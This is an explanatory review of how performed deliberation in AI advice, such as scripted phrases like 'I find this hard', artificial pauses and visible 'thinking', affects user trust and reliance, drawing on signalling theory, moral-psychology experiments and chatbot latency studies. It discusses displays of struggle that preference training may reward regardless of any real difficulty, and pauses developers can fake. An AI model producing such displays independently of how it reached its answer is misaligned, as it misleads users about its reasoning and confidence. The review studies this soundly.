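# Performed deliberation and moral hesitancy in AI advice, and their effect on user trust

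## What counts as a performed display, and how trust is measured

People ask AI systems for advice about money, illness, work and moral questions. The answer often comes with more than advice. An assistant such as ChatGPT may pause before it replies, show a running column of "thoughts", say that the choice is painful, express sympathy, or end with a warning to think it over. Psychologists and computer scientists study how these additions affect the user's trust, and whether they reflect anything about how the system reached its answer.

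Suppose a woman tells an assistant that a close friend, the bookkeeper at the charity where they both work, has been paying herself for invented expenses, and asks whether to report it. One version of the assistant immediately advises her to confront the friend, give her a week to confess to the director, and report the matter herself if the friend doesn't. It explains that donors gave the money for other people, and that the charity will be more lenient with someone who confesses than with someone it catches. A second version gives the same advice for the same reasons, but three dots pulse on the screen for ten seconds before the first word appears, the reply opens with "I find this hard", and it ends by urging her to be careful.

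Everything the second version adds is a *display*: any wording, pause or on-screen element that suggests the adviser is thinking, struggling, caring or unsure. "I find this hard" is also *moral hesitancy*, which here means saying that a moral choice is difficult, painful or uncertain. The two replies are a *matched pair* because they give the same advice and reasons, but only one includes the display. Matching is harder than it looks because an added phrase can change the advice for some readers. One reader might treat "Be careful" as padding, while another takes it as a hint to wait longer than a week.

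*Performed deliberation* is a display of deliberation that does not depend on how the model reached its answer or on how open the question was for it. A question is open for a model, roughly, if repeating or slightly rewording it can produce a different verdict. Suppose the assistant would give the same verdict on the bookkeeper a hundred times out of a hundred, but its verdicts on another dilemma would split evenly. If it writes "I find this hard" just as readily in both cases, the user can't tell from that sentence how open either question was for it.

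Calling a display "performed" does not imply that the model intends to deceive anyone. A waiter who calls every order an excellent choice need not mean to mislead the diners, and the same is true of a model that produces the same sentence for every dilemma. The term also leaves open whether the model feels anything. A system might sometimes have an inner state resembling difficulty, yet write the sentence every time, whether or not that state is present. A system with no feelings might write it only when its verdicts are unstable, and the sentence would then give users useful information.

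### Where the sentence comes from

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible word fragment is to come next in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, but at this stage it is not yet an adviser. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Given the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

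Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. Lambert divides this training into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference training adjusts it towards answers people prefer. The third kind, which is newer, rewards it for correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics or coding.

Preference training matters most for displays. People choose between answers to the same request, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score new answers by how much people would probably like them. The assistant then writes many answers, and the developers adjust it towards those that score well. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to put into numbers. "I find this hard" is style in this sense. If the people comparing answers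 prefer the ones that contain it, the assistant will learn to write it more often, and nothing in the procedure requires the question to be hard. Only data can show whether people do prefer those answers. But no program can check a verdict on the bookkeeper as it can check a sum, so human taste probably influences training more in moral advice than in mathematics.

Many current models also write a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. This text can change the answer because the model generates each new piece of text based on what came before. Some products show the user the chain, some show a summary and some hide it. *Visible thinking* means any text the user sees presented as the model's thoughts, and it is a display like any other. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of public chat records, warn that the reasoning text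 in those records does not reveal the computation inside the model. To find out whether a model had already settled on its answer, researchers need other methods, such as cutting the chain short or predicting the answer from the model's internal activity.

### Why words of struggle can carry weight

Between people, hesitation is often informative. A colleague who spends two days on the bookkeeper question and comes back looking tired probably cares about it, because someone who didn't would be unlikely to spend that time. Economists and biologists study this as signalling. Their older rule of thumb was that a signal is reliable when it burdens the sender, as a peacock's tail burdens the peacock.

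The rule needs a correction, which Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, put to the test with 196 students in Budapest. Some students played senders, whose quality was high or low and known only to themselves. Others played receivers, who saw a strong or a weak signal and decided whether to hand over a prize. The prize was worth 1,200 forints to the sender, whatever the sender's quality. In the condition that should produce honesty, the strong signal cost a high-quality sender 200 forints more than the weak one, and a low-quality sender 1,500 more. Bluffing therefore lost money and honesty made it. In general, a signal separates true senders from false ones when

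cost to a true sender < gain from being believed < cost to a false sender.

This gap between the two kinds of sender did far more to keep signals honest than the price honest senders paid. As long as the gap remained, communication stayed highly reliable even when high-quality senders were paid to signal. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model to reach the same conclusion for a wide class of such games: an honest signal can be free, or even pleasant to send. "Costly signal" is therefore a slightly misleading name for a signal that is harder to send falsely than truly.

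A language model needs almost no computation to produce "I find this hard", and nearly the same amount whether the question is open or settled. The sentence alone therefore doesn't show whether the model weighed the question. Readers used to dealing with people may still take it as evidence that the model did.

Economists call messages of this kind *cheap talk*: the speaker gives up nothing by sending them and isn't bound by them, and no one enforces their truth. Cheap talk can be meaningless, but according to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), economic theory allows it to inform when the two sides want sufficiently similar things, and a speaker can also earn credibility through a reliable record. A developer who wanted users to know which questions are open, and who trained the model accordingly, could make "I find this hard" informative. A developer who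 mainly wanted users to come back would have less reason to do so, and users would see the same words either way.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured what happened when a signal became easy to produce, using applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely used, tailoring an application to the job took effort, and that effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. An application one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

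The comparison with moral advice is only partly apt. Employers find out whether the work gets done, so they can learn that a polished application no longer means much. The woman at the charity may never find out whether the advice was good, let alone whether the assistant's hesitation reflected any real struggle. Everyday chat also gives users little to check. Among some 369,000 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the assistants' answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% included a written web address. A determined reader could at least try to look up the evidence an answer invokes, but the woman cannot check whether an expression of struggle reflects anything inside the model.

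### Trust, reliance and justified reliance

*Trust* is an attitude. Most of this research borrows its definition from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as the belief that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate an adviser on a scale. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as following the advice, staking money on it or changing an answer in response. In a common set-up, participants decide, hear the advice and then decide again, so researchers can see whether they changed their minds.

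*Justified reliance*, which most of the literature calls appropriate reliance, depends on the quality of the advice, so neither measure shows whether she was right to rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, adopts a two-part definition in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Following bad advice is over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is under-reliance.

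Under-reliance on a machine is a failing, so raising users' trust in it is not always harmful. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge images of skin lesions before and after AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong. When their first judgement was wrong and the advice was correct, the doctors took the advice in 139 of 1,384 cases. When their first judgement was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their judgement in 487 of 569. A display that made these doctors more willing to take advice might have helped their patients, if it did so mainly when the advice was correct.

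Trust ratings predict behaviour poorly. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that people who trust a system more do not necessarily depend on it more. The average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, ratings of trust rose twice as fast as use.

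People can follow a chatbot's advice even when they report little trust in it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model and were told the right answer after each. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer on all of the first four. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, these students gave it 2.5 out of 7. Yet on the fifth question, where the model disagreed with them again, 61% switched to its answer, compared with the roughly 40% expected from chance switching. The researchers had picked that question because the student was unsure of it, which partly explains the result. A rating reflects someone's general view of the adviser, whereas a decision also depends on what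 else they have to go on, which in this case was an uncertain guess of their own.

Convenience can also lead people to rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted their human instructors more than AI but relied more on the AI, partly because social barriers kept them from turning to the instructors.

Trust ratings are still useful. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated the always-wrong model well below one that had been right throughout (2.5 against 4.1), and they also followed it less (61% against 95%). The ratings ranked the two models correctly but were a poor guide to how much students would rely on the worse one. A higher rating for a hesitant reply is therefore decent evidence that people like it or think better of it, but weak evidence that more of them will follow its advice.

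Feedback made a large difference in a later experiment in the same paper. On the last question, the model argued against an answer that participants had gotten right and were confident in. Among those who had learned the right answers along the way, 67% gave in to a model with a perfect record and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Among those who had not, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People who receive moral advice are nearly always in a position like the second group's, with no feedback on the right answers.

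*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) points out the further difficulty that there may be no single correct answer to compare the advice with. Justified reliance still has meaning, but researchers have to study it indirectly. They can write two replies that recommend opposite actions and add the same hesitation to each. If the hesitation makes people more willing to follow both replies, it is increasing their reliance regardless of how good the advice is.

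### Four questions for an experiment on users

1. *What did the participants see or hear?* A ten-second pause, a page of visible thinking and the words "I find this hard" are different displays, and an effect of one is no evidence for another. An experiment that adds several at once cannot say which of them did the work.

2. *Did the researchers hold the advice fixed?* The reasons have to stay the same along with the verdict. Park and colleagues offered 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas and asked which they would rather consult. The most frequent choice, at 40%, was an adviser that argued from the participant's own values and recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. People evidently respond to reasons apart from conclusions, so a hesitant reply that also happens to argue better proves little about hesitation.

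3. *Did they measure trust by ratings or by behaviour?* Behaviour comes in kinds as well. In the same study the share of choices that went to no adviser at all rose from 12%, when the task was to consult one, to 38%, when the adviser would act on the person's behalf. Following a suggestion in a survey is a long way from reporting a friend.

4. *Did the display track anything real?* Where researchers script the hesitation themselves, it tracks nothing, by construction. That makes for a clean test of what the words do to people, and it leaves open whether the hesitation of a working assistant is performed. To learn that, someone has to examine the model.

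## Saying that a moral choice was hard

Most of the evidence on the effects of calling a moral choice hard comes from experiments in which people judge other people. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) includes one that closely resembles the matched pair about the bookkeeper. The speaker's verdict and reasons stayed the same, and only the reported difficulty changed.

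Everett and colleagues used a standard puzzle from moral psychology. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to save them is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. The researchers recruited participants online and showed them how another person on the same recruitment platform had judged the case. Some of these people endorsed the push, saying that it is better to save five lives than one. Others rejected it, saying that killing is simply wrong.

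About 70% of participants rejected the push themselves, and they generally thought better of others who did. An earlier experiment in the same paper measured this with a trust game played for real money. Participants had 30 cents and could send any share of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplied whatever they sent, and the partner decided how much to give back, so sending money meant trusting the partner to return some. Participants sent 59% of their money to a partner who had rejected the push and 40% to one who had endorsed it.

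### The footbridge experiment

Study 2 also varied how difficult the partner said the judgement was. Each of the 292 participants met one partner, who had either endorsed or rejected the push and had called the judgement either "very difficult" or "very easy".

Among partners who endorsed the killing, participants rated those who reported finding the choice difficult as more moral than those who reported finding it easy, by 0.55 standard deviations (d = 0.55), a medium-sized effect. The difference in trustworthiness ratings was smaller (d = 0.31) and not statistically significant. In the trust game, participants sent more money to partners who had rejected the push, and reported difficulty had no detectable effect.

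These null results are weaker than they look because only about 137 participants met an endorser, so each version had fewer than 70 readers. An experiment of that size would miss a true effect of d = 0.31 more than half the time, so the trust ratings are compatible with a modest gain or none. Everett and colleagues could not tell whether money is just a noisier measure than ratings or measures something different.

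Another experiment in the paper suggests that morality ratings and trust can differ. A soldier caught in a trap begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death, and the commander could kill him quickly instead. Participants rated a person who rejected the mercy killing as more moral than one who endorsed it (d = 0.47), yet they trusted the endorser with more money, 64% against 51%. Difficulty clearly improved morality ratings, but those ratings can't be used as a measure of trust.

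The participants in Study 2 also ranked all four kinds of partner by how much they would have liked to play with them. Partners who had rejected the push ranked highest, but endorsers ranked closer to them if they had found the decision difficult, a highly significant result. The ranking put "very easy" and "very difficult" side by side, which made the contrast obvious, whereas the people who gave the ratings had seen only one of the two. The ranking was also hypothetical, and no money depended on it.

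An Oxford University press release, which Medical Xpress carried as *Researchers help explain why we favor a black and white approach* (2016), stated that someone who had found the sacrifice difficult "was more trusted than someone who had found the decision easy". This overstates the paper's findings, since the rise in rated trust was not significant and there was no effect in the trust game.

The experiment also didn't include a partner who said nothing about difficulty, so the gap between "very difficult" and "very easy" could come from admiration for someone who struggles, distaste for someone who finds it very easy to endorse a killing, or both. This matters for AI advice because an assistant that doesn't write "I find this hard" will usually not mention difficulty at all, and will hardly ever say that the question was very easy.

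Everett and colleagues attribute the result to what difficulty reveals about a person's reluctance to kill. Someone who endorses the push easily seems to feel little reluctance, while someone who endorses it with difficulty seems to have felt reluctance and overridden it. People look for that reluctance in a partner. The researchers contrast this with a rival explanation, that people are put off by any inclination to trade lives against each other. If that alone explained the result, someone who rejected the push easily should look better than someone who struggled to reject it, since the struggle shows some temptation.

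The ratings leaned the same way. Among partners who rejected the push, those who had found the decision difficult scored lower on morality (d = 0.29) and trust (d = 0.25), though neither difference was significant. Difficulty raised trust in endorsers about as much as it lowered trust in rejecters, and the data don't clearly favour either explanation. A simpler explanation for both results is that saying a choice was hard moves the speaker's reputation partway towards that of someone who made the opposite choice.

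### When hesitation counts against a person

If that account is right, hesitating over a good act should lower people's opinion of the person who does it. *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) tested this by varying how long a decision took. In the first experiment, 119 people read about Justin and Nate, who had each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate decided only after long and careful deliberation. Half the participants learned that both men had handed the wallet in, and half that both had kept the money. Participants thought better of Justin when both men had handed the wallet in, and better of Nate when both had kept the money. Both differences were large and highly significant.

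In the second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a poor mother of two who works for a rich man with a suspicious interest in her son. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. She takes either three seconds or three days to answer, and either accepts or refuses. Each student read only one version. Those who read that she accepted judged her more harshly if she had taken three seconds. Those who read that she refused judged her a little more favourably if she had taken three seconds, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Based on the published test statistics, the two effects were roughly 0.5 and 0.2 standard deviations. The morality ratings in the footbridge experiment follow much the same pattern. In both experiments, struggling over a choice that looks bad improved judgments of the person somewhat more than struggling over a choice that looks good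 worsened them.

Critcher and colleagues also asked students to rate how strongly Pamela wanted to protect her children and how strongly she wanted money, then subtracted the second rating from the first. When she refused, the difference favoured her children by 3.89 if she had decided in three seconds and by 2.78 if she had taken three days. When she accepted, it favoured money by 3.32 after three seconds and by 1.68 after three days. The students took a slow decision as a sign of mixed motives, which made her seem less greedy when she accepted and less devoted to her children when she refused.

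Hesitation can also reduce trust in much smaller matters. *Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought*, a blog post by researchers who later repeated an experiment on the subject, gives the example of asking a colleague for some cardboard boxes. If the colleague pauses awkwardly before saying yes, you think a little less of them. The original experiment, published by Jillian Jordan and colleagues in 2016, suggested that people place less trust in helpers who check what helping will cost them, or who take a long time to decide, than in helpers who just help. People also seemed to know this, and calculated less when others could see them doing it.

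Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one central result from each of 26 published experiments. The result from the paper by Jordan and colleagues did not replicate in a sample of 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, the paper's entry in a public atlas of replications, lists only this attempt. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one of the paper's results, so the failure doesn't show whether the others would hold up.

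Engeler and Raihani (2024) made a second, larger attempt in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, running five experiments with about 13,000 people. In one of them, a participant learns that a player has kept all the money another player entrusted to him. The participant can pay to give the victim 15 pence. She knows this will cost her between nothing and 10 pence, and she can look up the exact price before deciding. An observer then plays a trust game with her.

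Observers sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who had not looked at the price and 60.6% to helpers who had. The difference was not significant, although a Bayesian analysis gave some support for a real effect. Among observers who had understood the rules best, the figures were 68.3% and 62.7%, a difference that was just significant. The researchers wrote in the blog post that they had "largely replicated" the original findings, but in the paper they called the evidence on observers' trust mixed. If the effect is real, it is probably a few percentage points.

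Other results from this experiment were clearer. Helpers who had not looked at the price gave back 48.7% of what they received, against 43.5% for those who had looked, so looking was some indication of how much a person would return. Participants also looked less often when the observer would find out (69%) than when nobody could see them do it (78%). Some people put on a show of not deliberating because that makes a good impression in this setting.

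The pattern did not extend to punishment. When participants could pay to take money away from the cheat, observers gave slightly more to punishers who had checked the price or taken longer to decide, but neither difference was significant. Engeler and Raihani had expected the motive to be harder to judge here, since someone who hesitates before harming another person may be thinking of that person rather than her own money. Reporting a friend to the director is closer to punishing a cheat than to lending boxes, so an adviser who recommends it reluctantly may or may not benefit from the hesitation.

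Whether a choice looks bad also depends on the observer's own morality. In the footbridge experiments by Everett and colleagues, participants who themselves endorsed the push mostly showed no preference between the two kinds of partner. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, varied five features of such dilemmas, including whether the harm was fatal and whether it resulted from action or inaction. These features affected trust somewhat, but participants' own morality affected it much more. Participants favoured people who shared their view, whether that meant putting outcomes first or rejecting the harm. The study did not vary difficulty. But if struggling with a choice moves a speaker's reputation towards that of the opposite camp, saying "I find this hard" could increase one reader's trust and reduce another's.

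These judgements of character are not always accurate. Everett and colleagues stress that they measured how trustworthy people seem, not how trustworthy they are. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* compares the two, using a version of the puzzle in which the stranger falls through a trapdoor. Those who rejected the sacrifice seemed more trustworthy than those who endorsed it, but they were no more trustworthy when they held other people's money. Everett and colleagues suggest that stating firm moral rules could be an honest signal, because a cheat who declares that lying is always wrong risks exposure as a hypocrite. Calling a decision difficult carries no such risk, so an untrustworthy person can say it as easily as a trustworthy one.

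### From people to AI advisers

These findings may not carry over to an assistant, for two reasons. Users may not believe that a program can feel reluctant, so calling a choice hard would not reveal any reluctance to them. They also want something different from an adviser than participants in a trust game want from a partner. The participants need a partner who won't keep their money, while the woman at the charity needs an adviser with good judgement, and hesitation could make an adviser's judgement seem worse. Critcher and colleagues' readers rated the certainty of Justin, who decided quickly, at 6.17 out of 7 and that of Nate, who decided slowly, at 2.33. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) note in their review of earlier research that people infer an adviser's expertise partly from confidence. An adviser who finds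 the question hard may therefore seem kinder but less competent.

In their own experiment, Krügel and colleagues varied a different addition to the advice, the argument for it. In May 2023 they showed people a question about the footbridge dilemma and an answer that ChatGPT had written some months earlier. The answer advised for or against sacrificing one stranger to save five people. Half the participants saw only the sentence of advice, without the argument. The researchers also told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor". They then asked whether it was right to push the stranger, and analysed the responses of the 1,269 people who correctly recalled both the adviser and the advice.

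| Adviser | Argument included | Judged the push right after advice to push | Judged the push right after advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from the argument. Excluding people who misremembered the advice may have inflated its measured effect somewhat, since they had probably paid less attention to it, but this can hardly explain gaps of 43 to 59 percentage points.

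Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had read an argument rated the advice more plausible than those who had not (4.31 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6). They also rated ChatGPT's moral authority higher (2.79 against 2.29). So an addition can make advice look better without changing how many people follow it. Adding "I find this hard" might well have the same effect.

Krügel and colleagues suspect that people follow moral advice because a dilemma is unpleasant and advice offers a way out of it. If they are right, people might be less likely to follow an adviser who dwells on how painful the choice is, because that brings back some of the unpleasantness, though the experiment did not test this.

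The footbridge dilemma is very different from what people ask chatbots about. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examines everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others, such as who gets the last slice of pizza. In the first study, all participants read advice written by a language model, but some believed a human philosopher had written it. Participants rated the supposed human advisers as more trustworthy, but changed their minds just as much when they thought the advice came from a model.

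In the second study, participants first used a working language model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or inappropriate, rambling advice. Everyone then received the same prepared advice on the everyday dilemmas. Neither the model's earlier performance nor the trust people reported in it affected how far they moved towards that advice. This fits the experiment by Jones and colleagues in which many students who received no feedback gave in to a model that had always been wrong.

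The third study varied the reasons given for the advice. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice without any, while patently absurd reasons may have put people off. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately, asking roughly whether it seems good enough. They find this worrying because someone who defers to advice learns less than someone who weighs the reasons for it.

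These results make it doubtful that moral hesitancy affects reliance much through trust. Landes and colleagues twice found that differences in trust did not produce differences in persuasion. So even if "I find this hard" makes an assistant seem more decent, as difficulty did for people who endorsed the push, the woman at the charity may like the assistant better and be no more likely to report her friend. Hesitancy could still affect which assistant she turns to next time. In the footbridge experiment, too, difficulty left the money unchanged but changed whom participants said they would pick as a partner.

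### Testing it directly

Experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues show that people readily take moral advice from a language model, without much regard to what accompanies it. In neither case did the adviser call the choice hard. Testing whether admitting difficulty changes how people respond would require an experiment that adds the admission without changing the advice.

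Such an experiment could use the bookkeeper case. Participants would read it, give their own verdict and rate how sure they were. Each would then receive a reply that recommended either reporting the friend or keeping quiet. The reply would open with "I find this hard", "This one is clear to me", or neither, and the rest of the wording would stay the same. The footbridge experiment had no version with neither opening, which is needed to tell whether admitting difficulty raises people's opinion of the adviser or claiming ease lowers it. Comparing a warm chatbot with a formal one would not isolate the effect of the admission, since the two differ in many other ways.

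A second case should have an answer that nearly everyone accepts, such as handing in a found wallet. If people respond to "I find this hard" from an assistant as they would from a person, the phrase should make them more willing to follow advice that looks harsh and less willing to follow advice that looks obviously right. If they take it mainly as a lack of confidence, it should make them less willing to follow either. Telling half the participants that the adviser is human would show whether any difference is specific to machines.

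The researchers would need separate ratings for morality, trustworthiness and competence, because hesitation could raise some and lower others. They should also record whether participants change their verdict and which adviser they choose for a further dilemma. Participants should restate what the adviser recommended and how firmly, so the researchers can check that the replies match. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.31, the experiment would need about 165 people for each version of the reply, well over twice as many as in the footbridge study. Showing that the effect differs between the two cases could take more people.

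To test whether users respond to real difficulty, the researchers could attach the same admission of difficulty to some dilemmas on which a model has a settled answer and to others on which it doesn't. The model's own difficulty ratings would be enough to sort the dilemmas only if they matched how it chooses. If users responded to the admission just as strongly on the settled dilemmas, they would be responding to the words alone.

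## Pausing before the answer

In the bookkeeper example, the second assistant showed the woman three pulsing dots for ten seconds before the first word appeared. A pause is easier to test than a phrase such as "be careful", because adding a pause doesn't change the wording of the advice. It is also easy to fake, since a developer only has to delay the text.

For *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) built a chat window much like ChatGPT's, connected it to GPT-4o, and held each reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. During the wait, users saw a pulsing cursor with no label such as "thinking". The 240 participants were American adults who already used AI assistants at least once a month. Each was randomly assigned one delay for a set of three tasks. About half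 did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wants to leave marketing and become a full-time artist.

Participants then rated the assistant on seven scales from 1 to 7. Those who had waited 2 seconds rated its answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Based on the published means and spreads, ratings after the shortest wait were about a third of a standard deviation lower than after either of the others. The delay accounted for 3.7% of the variation in these ratings (partial η² = 0.037). Participants also rated the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 compared with 6.19), while ratings after 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. With seven scales, one or two differences could arise by chance. The thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007) would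 just remain significant after the usual correction for seven tests, but the usefulness result (p = 0.028) would not.

Another scale measured participants' trust in the information the assistant gave them. The delay had no detectable effect on this trust, though with about 80 people per delay, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The chatbot logs showed that participants sent about as many prompts, and copied and pasted about as often, whether they waited 2 seconds or 20. The logs didn't record whether people took the chatbot's advice, so they provide little evidence about reliance.

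Tan and colleagues asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it had affected them. Of these, 43 (31%) thought the AI was thinking or processing, and some of them expected a better answer. Another 63 (45%) said the delay made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem. The pause depended on neither the question nor the answer, so it was performed deliberation in the strict sense, and those 43 participants took it for real deliberation. Deliberation can also feel personal. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), where the chatbot showed written thoughts during the wait, people using it for emotional support felt that it was pausing to think about them.

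### The same words, streamed or shown at once

A much larger study, *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), used questions that people had typed for their own purposes on compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. A visitor enters a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one of them or declare a tie. These votes are used to rank models, and developers can also use them in preference training. The study found that the very fastest answers were at a heavy disadvantage, although the site's designers had expected fast answers to have an advantage.

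Their main evidence is a by-product of an attempt to save money. From March 2026 the site stored the models' answers to opening questions. When a later visitor typed the same question and got the same model, the software chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a new one. New answers *streamed* (appeared on the screen bit by bit as the model produced them). The programmers meant replays to imitate streaming, but a fault shortened the pauses between the pieces of text, so a typical replay filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 for a typical new answer. Because the same model wrote both kinds of answer and chance decided which one a visitor saw, a difference in votes should come from the delivery.

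Replays won 22% of the 474 decisive (non-tied) votes in which they faced a new answer. When Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. Across the 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms, the same text won on average 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. This last comparison isn't fully random, since every text had to be new before it could be a replay, but it rules out the explanation that the stored answers were simply worse.

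Voters could also tick reasons for their choice. When a text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete than when the same text streamed, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. People tick these optional labels along with the vote, so some may be justifying a choice they had already made. Still, the text was equally accurate either way, and voters who ticked "incorrect" at least found that label plausible.

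The penalty is probably smaller when someone asks for advice, because they normally see one answer at a time. Visitors to compar:IA could watch one answer being written beside another that was already complete. They could also give a thumbs-up to an individual answer, which let Chen and colleagues check how much that contrast mattered. When both answers streamed, 5.6% of answers got a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a streaming answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. By this measure, about half the penalty remained without the contrast.

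The questions were also very different from requests for moral advice. Only questions that several people had typed identically could produce a replay, and many were as short as a request for the capital of France. A direct test found no clear trend with answer length, although the estimated penalty was larger for answers of more than 1,500 characters (48 points) than for those under 300 (19 points). That difference might suggest a stronger effect on advice, which tends to be long.

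### First word, flow of text and total time

Instant answers may do badly, but Chen and colleagues found no detectable advantage for slower ones in some 80,000 votes between streaming answers. Hard questions and long answers take more time, so they used congestion to isolate the effect of delay. On a day when a model was slow for other visitors, it was usually slow for a given visitor too, for reasons unconnected with her question. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait ran from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4.

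Longer waits made visitors less likely to ask a second question. Across 324,029 conversations, 23.1% of visitors asked one, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where waits were typically about one to two minutes. There was a similar drop in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but most of it came between the very fastest replies and the next fastest. The drop probably reflects impatience. People also stop asking when they have what they need, but a busy server is unlikely to make an answer more satisfying.

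These results seem to contradict the laboratory experiment, in which a longer wait made answers look more thoughtful, but the two studies changed different parts of the wait. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and kept the writing speed fixed. The lottery on compar:IA stopped the text from appearing gradually. Congestion lengthened the total time to the last word, which was already 20 seconds for a typical streaming answer.

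A delay before the first word could hardly have affected the votes, because compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have begun, so a model that was slow to start also held up its rival. Any credit for seeming to think before answering would have gone to both answers or to neither. The measures also differ, since an answer can seem slightly more thoughtful without seeming better than the one beside it. Laboratory participants had to finish three tasks to be paid, while website visitors could leave, which may be why only the website visitors asked less.

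In both studies, very quick answers fared worse and extra waiting soon stopped helping. Even in the laboratory, a 20-second wait did no more for thoughtfulness than a 9-second one. Neither study shows that a ten-second pause would make the woman at the charity trust the advice more, and the only direct measure of trust did not change.

Research on travel and dating websites had already tested the effect of visible work separately from the effect of waiting. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people search for a flight on a mock travel site. Most of them waited between 10 and 60 seconds, and everyone got the same list of flights. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw the names of the airlines the site was supposedly searching and fares appearing one by one. The visible search raised the average rating of the service's value from 4.96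 to 5.36 on a 7-point scale. Longer waits tended to lower the rating, with or without the visible search.

In a second experiment, 118 people used two such sites and said which they would choose. One gave its results at once, and the other took 30 or 60 seconds.

| What the slower site showed | Preferred it with a 30-second wait | Preferred it with a 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| A visible search | 62% | 63% |
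| A progress bar only | 42% | 23% |

Buell and Norton attribute the effect to gratitude. People who saw the search thought the site had made more effort for them, felt more appreciative, and valued the service more. Seeing the work mattered much more than how much work was done. People noticed when the site reported searching 36 sources instead of 3, but the difference had no significant effect on how they valued the service.

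A silent wait made the travel site less attractive but made the chatbot seem a little more thoughtful. This may be because people are used to reading meaning into a pause before someone replies, but not into a progress bar.

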